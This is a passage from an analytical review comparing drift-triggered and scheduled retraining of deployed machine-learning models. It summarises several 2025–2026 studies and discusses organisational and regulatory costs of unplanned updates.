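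The size of the gaps also depends on how severe the changes were. After the change, the frozen model classified only 28.7% of the network traffic correctly, far worse than a coin toss, which suggests that the new rule reversed much of the old one. Dasari had also rejected three of five candidate real datasets as unsuitable, including the card-fraud collection, whose inputs shifted without a steady loss of accuracy. Only 3.5% of its payments were fraudulent, which made the errors so uneven that ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the midpoint in 51 of 54 trial settings. On data like this, refitting may not be worthwhile, but a trigger would keep prompting refits.

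### Studies in which triggers did better

Katz (2026), in *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining*, starts from a different measure of staleness. Learning debt is the divergence between what the deployed model assumes about its parameters and what it would assume if it had kept learning from all the new data. A filter converts the debt into a probability ρ that the model is stale. Refitting a model that is not stale costs c_churn in needless disruption, and keeping a stale one for another period costs c_wait. The expected cost of refitting is then (1 − ρ)c_churn and that of waiting is ρc_wait, so the company should refit when

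$$\rho > \frac{c_{\text{churn}}}{c_{\text{churn}} + c_{\text{wait}}}$$

If a needless refit costs twice as much as a period of waiting, the threshold is two-thirds.

For each type of change, Katz simulated a linear model over 200 periods under 24 combinations of cost ratio and frequency of change. The exact version of the rule measured the debt directly, while the observable version used a weighted mix of three monitoring measures. The table shows the number of combinations, out of 24, in which each version cost less than a rival policy. One rival, CUSUM, adds up how much worse the deployed model scores than an updated copy and triggers retraining when the sum passes a fixed level.

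| Type of change | Exact debt beats a refit every 10 periods | Exact debt beats the best of four fixed intervals | Exact debt beats CUSUM | Observable mix beats a refit every 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 15 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Gradual | 24 | 24 | 6 | 13 |
| Noisier outcomes | 17 | 17 | 9 | 0 |

Measuring the debt exactly requires running an updated copy of the model beside the deployed one. A company with such a copy has already done most of the computing, and the rule only decides whether to release the copy. Observable signals may still be useful even though the observable mix failed, because Katz combined them crudely and did not calibrate the result. CUSUM uses one of the same three measures, and it cost less than the exact-debt rule in most combinations.

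The simulations also favor triggers because, after an abrupt change, a single refit fixes the model permanently and every later scheduled refit counts as needless. Under gradual drift, Katz and Dasari reach opposite conclusions about calendars, partly because they penalize refits differently. Dasari's calendar could use its whole refit budget without penalty, while Katz's was penalized for each unnecessary refit.

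Katz, who works at Airbnb, also replayed two years of the company's forecasts of how far ahead guests book. A change in payment policy on January 26, 2024 shifted bookings towards nearer dates. The debt rule would have triggered a refit on March 8, while the existing half-yearly calendar did so on June 28. Over the two years, the rule's total penalty was 3.33 units and the calendar's was 9.33, with a needless refit again penalised twice as much as a week of staleness. A quarterly calendar would have scored about 7.7, so the rule's advantage doesn't come only from the existing calendar being slow. The advantage still depends on a single shock whose date Katz knew.

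*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested an irregular retraining policy on 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018. The policy refitted a model that predicts loan defaults when its inputs had shifted a lot, and only recalibrated it when the inputs had shifted moderately and its predicted probabilities were inaccurate. Over nine years, it refitted the model once and recalibrated it twice. The average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.661 for yearly refitting and 0.608 for no updates. The policy therefore kept about 62% of the gain from yearly refitting, at an estimated cost of 12 units instead of 45, or 73% less.

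That saving depends on their own prices of five units for a refit and one for a recalibration. One refit and two recalibrations cost 7, so the total of 12 seems to include the model's first training, although the model without updates has a cost of zero. They also chose the trigger's thresholds by comparing 23 distinct policies on the same nine years, which no lender can do in advance. None of the fixed schedules refitted as rarely as the trigger, so one refit at an arbitrary date might have done as well. However, the yearly schedule had an unfair advantage, because the model for 2015 learned from the outcomes of loans issued in 2014, and a lender would not yet know many of those outcomes. Even so, a large lender seems unlikely to accept a worse ranking of a million borrowers to avoid seven or eight refits in nine years.

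Rahman and Tabassum argue that the trigger keeps performance steadier. With it, AUROC and calibration changed slightly less from year to year than under yearly refits, but with only nine years of data the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also found that recalibrating every year lowered the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026 but made performance less steady than leaving the model alone, probably because each correction fit the quirks of a single year.

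Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used a contextual bandit to choose when to update a model that predicts late flight arrivals. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that tries actions, records the rewards and learns to choose the actions that worked best in similar situations. After every 200 flights, it decided whether to update the model. It updated at 1.6% of these decisions and reached an F1 of 0.207, compared with 0.172 for updating at every tenth decision. It also spent 88% less time on updates, 0.3 seconds instead of 2.3.

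The flight model had learned almost nothing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of late flights it caught and the share of punctual flights it passed, was 0.506, and guessing gives 0.5. Since 17.5% of the flights were late, calling every flight late would give an F1 of about 0.30. A comparison of schedules for such a model is poor evidence about when to retrain a good one, but it does show that a learned schedule can depend heavily on the choice of reward. When Valli and Ji rewarded accuracy instead of F1, the bandit made 169 updates instead of 8, and F1 was lower. The fixed drift threshold they had tuned on flights also did not transfer reliably to electricity data.

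In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues report a better result with a trigger that needs no labels. They sorted 23,190 malicious Android apps by date and divided them into batches of 50. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the apps in a reference batch, and the trigger fires when the share of apps outside the boundary changes by more than a set amount. With a small neural network as the classifier, accuracy was 0.967 with a refit on every batch, 0.949 with refits only when the trigger fired, and 0.825 with no refits. Using the trigger avoided more than 65% of the refits and kept about 87% of the accuracy gained by refitting on every batch.

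A real detector would do worse on all three schedules. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned every model on the test apps, and call the result an "oracle-style upper bound". Each refit used only 30 apps from each of two families and took effect immediately. The models also distinguished one malware family from another, rather than malware from harmless apps. The comparison does not include refitting on every third batch, which would have used about as many refits as the trigger and shown whether the trigger's timing helped.

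*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) did give all policies the same update budget. Its own policy keeps a running total. With a budget of one update in every ten steps, each update adds 0.9 to the total and each step without one subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. The policy updates the model when a score based on the recent rise in the model's errors exceeds a threshold that grows with this total. A false alarm therefore makes the next update harder to trigger only for a while, whereas Dasari's triggers used up fixed budgets that did not recover. Piaseczny and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any excess over the budget, averaged per step, shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

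The experiments simulated drift by replacing images in one style with images in another, such as photographs with sketches. When the style changed in sudden bursts, accuracy averaged 72.8% with irregular updates and 65.1% with updates at equal intervals. On a second collection, of handwritten and printed digits, irregular updates led by about 8 points under bursts. When new images arrived slowly, they led by about 6 points on the first collection and less than 2 on the second. A simpler trigger with the same budget, which fired when the error rose above its recent maximum, did worse than equal intervals under slow, repeated change, at 54.5% against 61.0%.

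This is the best evidence for triggers, because the gain comes from timing alone and is largest for abrupt changes, as the cost calculation predicts. However, the changes were artificial, and Piaseczny and colleagues had to tune the policy's constants. Each update was also just a few steps of further training, so an unnecessary one used far less of the budget than a full refit and release would.

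### Intervals that vary by plan

A company that knows when its model will age fastest can get some of the benefit of a trigger without a monitor. Suppose that, for each day of its age, the payments model loses $400 a day in the two months before Christmas and $40 a day in the other ten months. The average is still $100, and the best schedule with equal intervals costs $632 a day. Refitting every 3.2 days before Christmas and every 10 days otherwise costs $544 a day, a saving of 14%. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold difference in the speed of loss calls for intervals that differ by a factor of only about three.

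Even without drift, a new model improves as data accumulates, but each further example helps less than the one before, which is a reason to lengthen the intervals between updates over time. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that updating after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 examples, and so on, leads to at most twice as many expected errors as updating after every example.

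The proof compares neighbouring stretches of the data. Let e(t) be the error rate of a model trained on t examples, and suppose it never rises as t grows. Under the doubling schedule, the model trained on τ examples makes about τ × e(τ) errors on the next τ examples. A company that retrains after every example had at most τ examples to learn from during the previous τ/2 predictions, so it made at least (τ/2) × e(τ) errors on them. The doubling schedule therefore makes at most twice as many errors on each stretch as continuous retraining made on the stretch before, and adding up the stretches gives the result.

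For a million examples, the doubling schedule needs 20 updates. At worst it makes twice as many errors as continuous retraining, but if the error rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, it makes only about 21% more. A company that knows how the error rate falls can get by with far fewer updates. Under the same 1/√t curve, four updates after about 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 examples keep the errors to a little over twice those of continuous retraining. When Sima and colleagues tried a schedule of this kind on up to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, it made three to four times as many errors as a model that took a small learning step after every image. That many extra errors would be a serious problem for a bank, but they may be acceptable where each release is very expensive.

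These results assume that nothing changes and that some model in the family gets every label right. When the true rule changes at unknown times, Sima and colleagues' algorithm compares the model's errors since the last update with the number the learning curve predicts. If there are too many errors, it discards the older data and starts again with short intervals between updates. So after an abrupt change it refits several times in quick succession and then slows down. Soukup and colleagues' internet traffic classifier also sometimes needed several refits in a row. The algorithm requires an estimate of how many changes to expect.

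Under gradual drift, the intervals between updates cannot keep growing. If the distribution shifts by up to γ with each example, the number of updates in the guarantee is proportional to γ^(1/3) times the length of the stream, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average interval is then about γ^(−1/3) examples, or 100 for γ = 0.000001, however long the system has been running. A company with a new fraud model could start by doubling the interval after each update, then switch to equal intervals once it has enough recent data to fill the best training window, about 6,300 payments in the slow-drift example.

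Someone has to estimate in advance how quickly the model learns, because past errors alone are not enough to decide when to retrain. Sima and colleagues prove that if only two updates are possible, any rule based only on past errors will do badly for at least one of two particular model families, and the gap between its errors and the minimum grows as the stream gets longer.

### What unplanned updates cost an organisation

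The calculations so far use a cost of $2,000 for every update. Unplanned updates usually cost more, partly because they require spare capacity that sometimes sits idle. A company that refits 100 models once a week can spread the work evenly, at about 14 refits a day. If triggers fire independently at the same average rate, the daily number varies, and the company needs capacity for about 24 refits a day to cover 99% of days. A shock that affects all the models together, as the pandemic did in hospitals, could set off most of the triggers in the same week.

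Staff are harder to keep in reserve than computers. The burdens of retraining that Katz lists include validation, governance and disruption to people who have built their work around the model's behaviour, and an alarm does not make any of these quicker. In the example of the thieves' new trick, the company loses $3,000 for each day it waits for someone to test the new version. A company that cannot test a version within a few days of an alarm benefits little from a monitor that detects drift quickly.

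Irregular releases also make versions hard to compare. With 1,000 frauds a day, a version's catch rate is known to within about 0.4 points if it serves for ten days, but only to within about 0.9 points if it serves for two. Triggered releases add a bias because they follow unusually bad periods. In Dasari's simulations, a false alarm occurred only when the error rate exceeded 27%, and the error rate over the next 200 predictions would have averaged 23.8% whether or not the model changed. A team comparing the error before and after would credit a useless refit with an improvement of more than 3 points. The team can avoid this by keeping the old version scoring the same cases in the background for a while.

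Regulated models also need approval. Rahman and Tabassum note that after a sudden shift in credit scores, risk committees and regulators may have to approve new cut-offs even if the model has become more accurate. If each approval takes a month, a trigger that detects a change in two days saves little time.

Some regulators accept changes that a company has described in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the maker will collect data, retrain and test. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification normally requires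 a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so this rule would cover a lender's default model but not the payments company's classifier.

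Advance approval works for triggered retraining as well as scheduled retraining, provided that the company's plan specifies the trigger's threshold, the data to be used and the tests that a new version must pass. It helps least with changes that nobody foresaw. If an abrupt change calls for a new input or a different type of model, the refit falls outside the plan and needs ordinary approval, which delays it when a fast reaction would help most.
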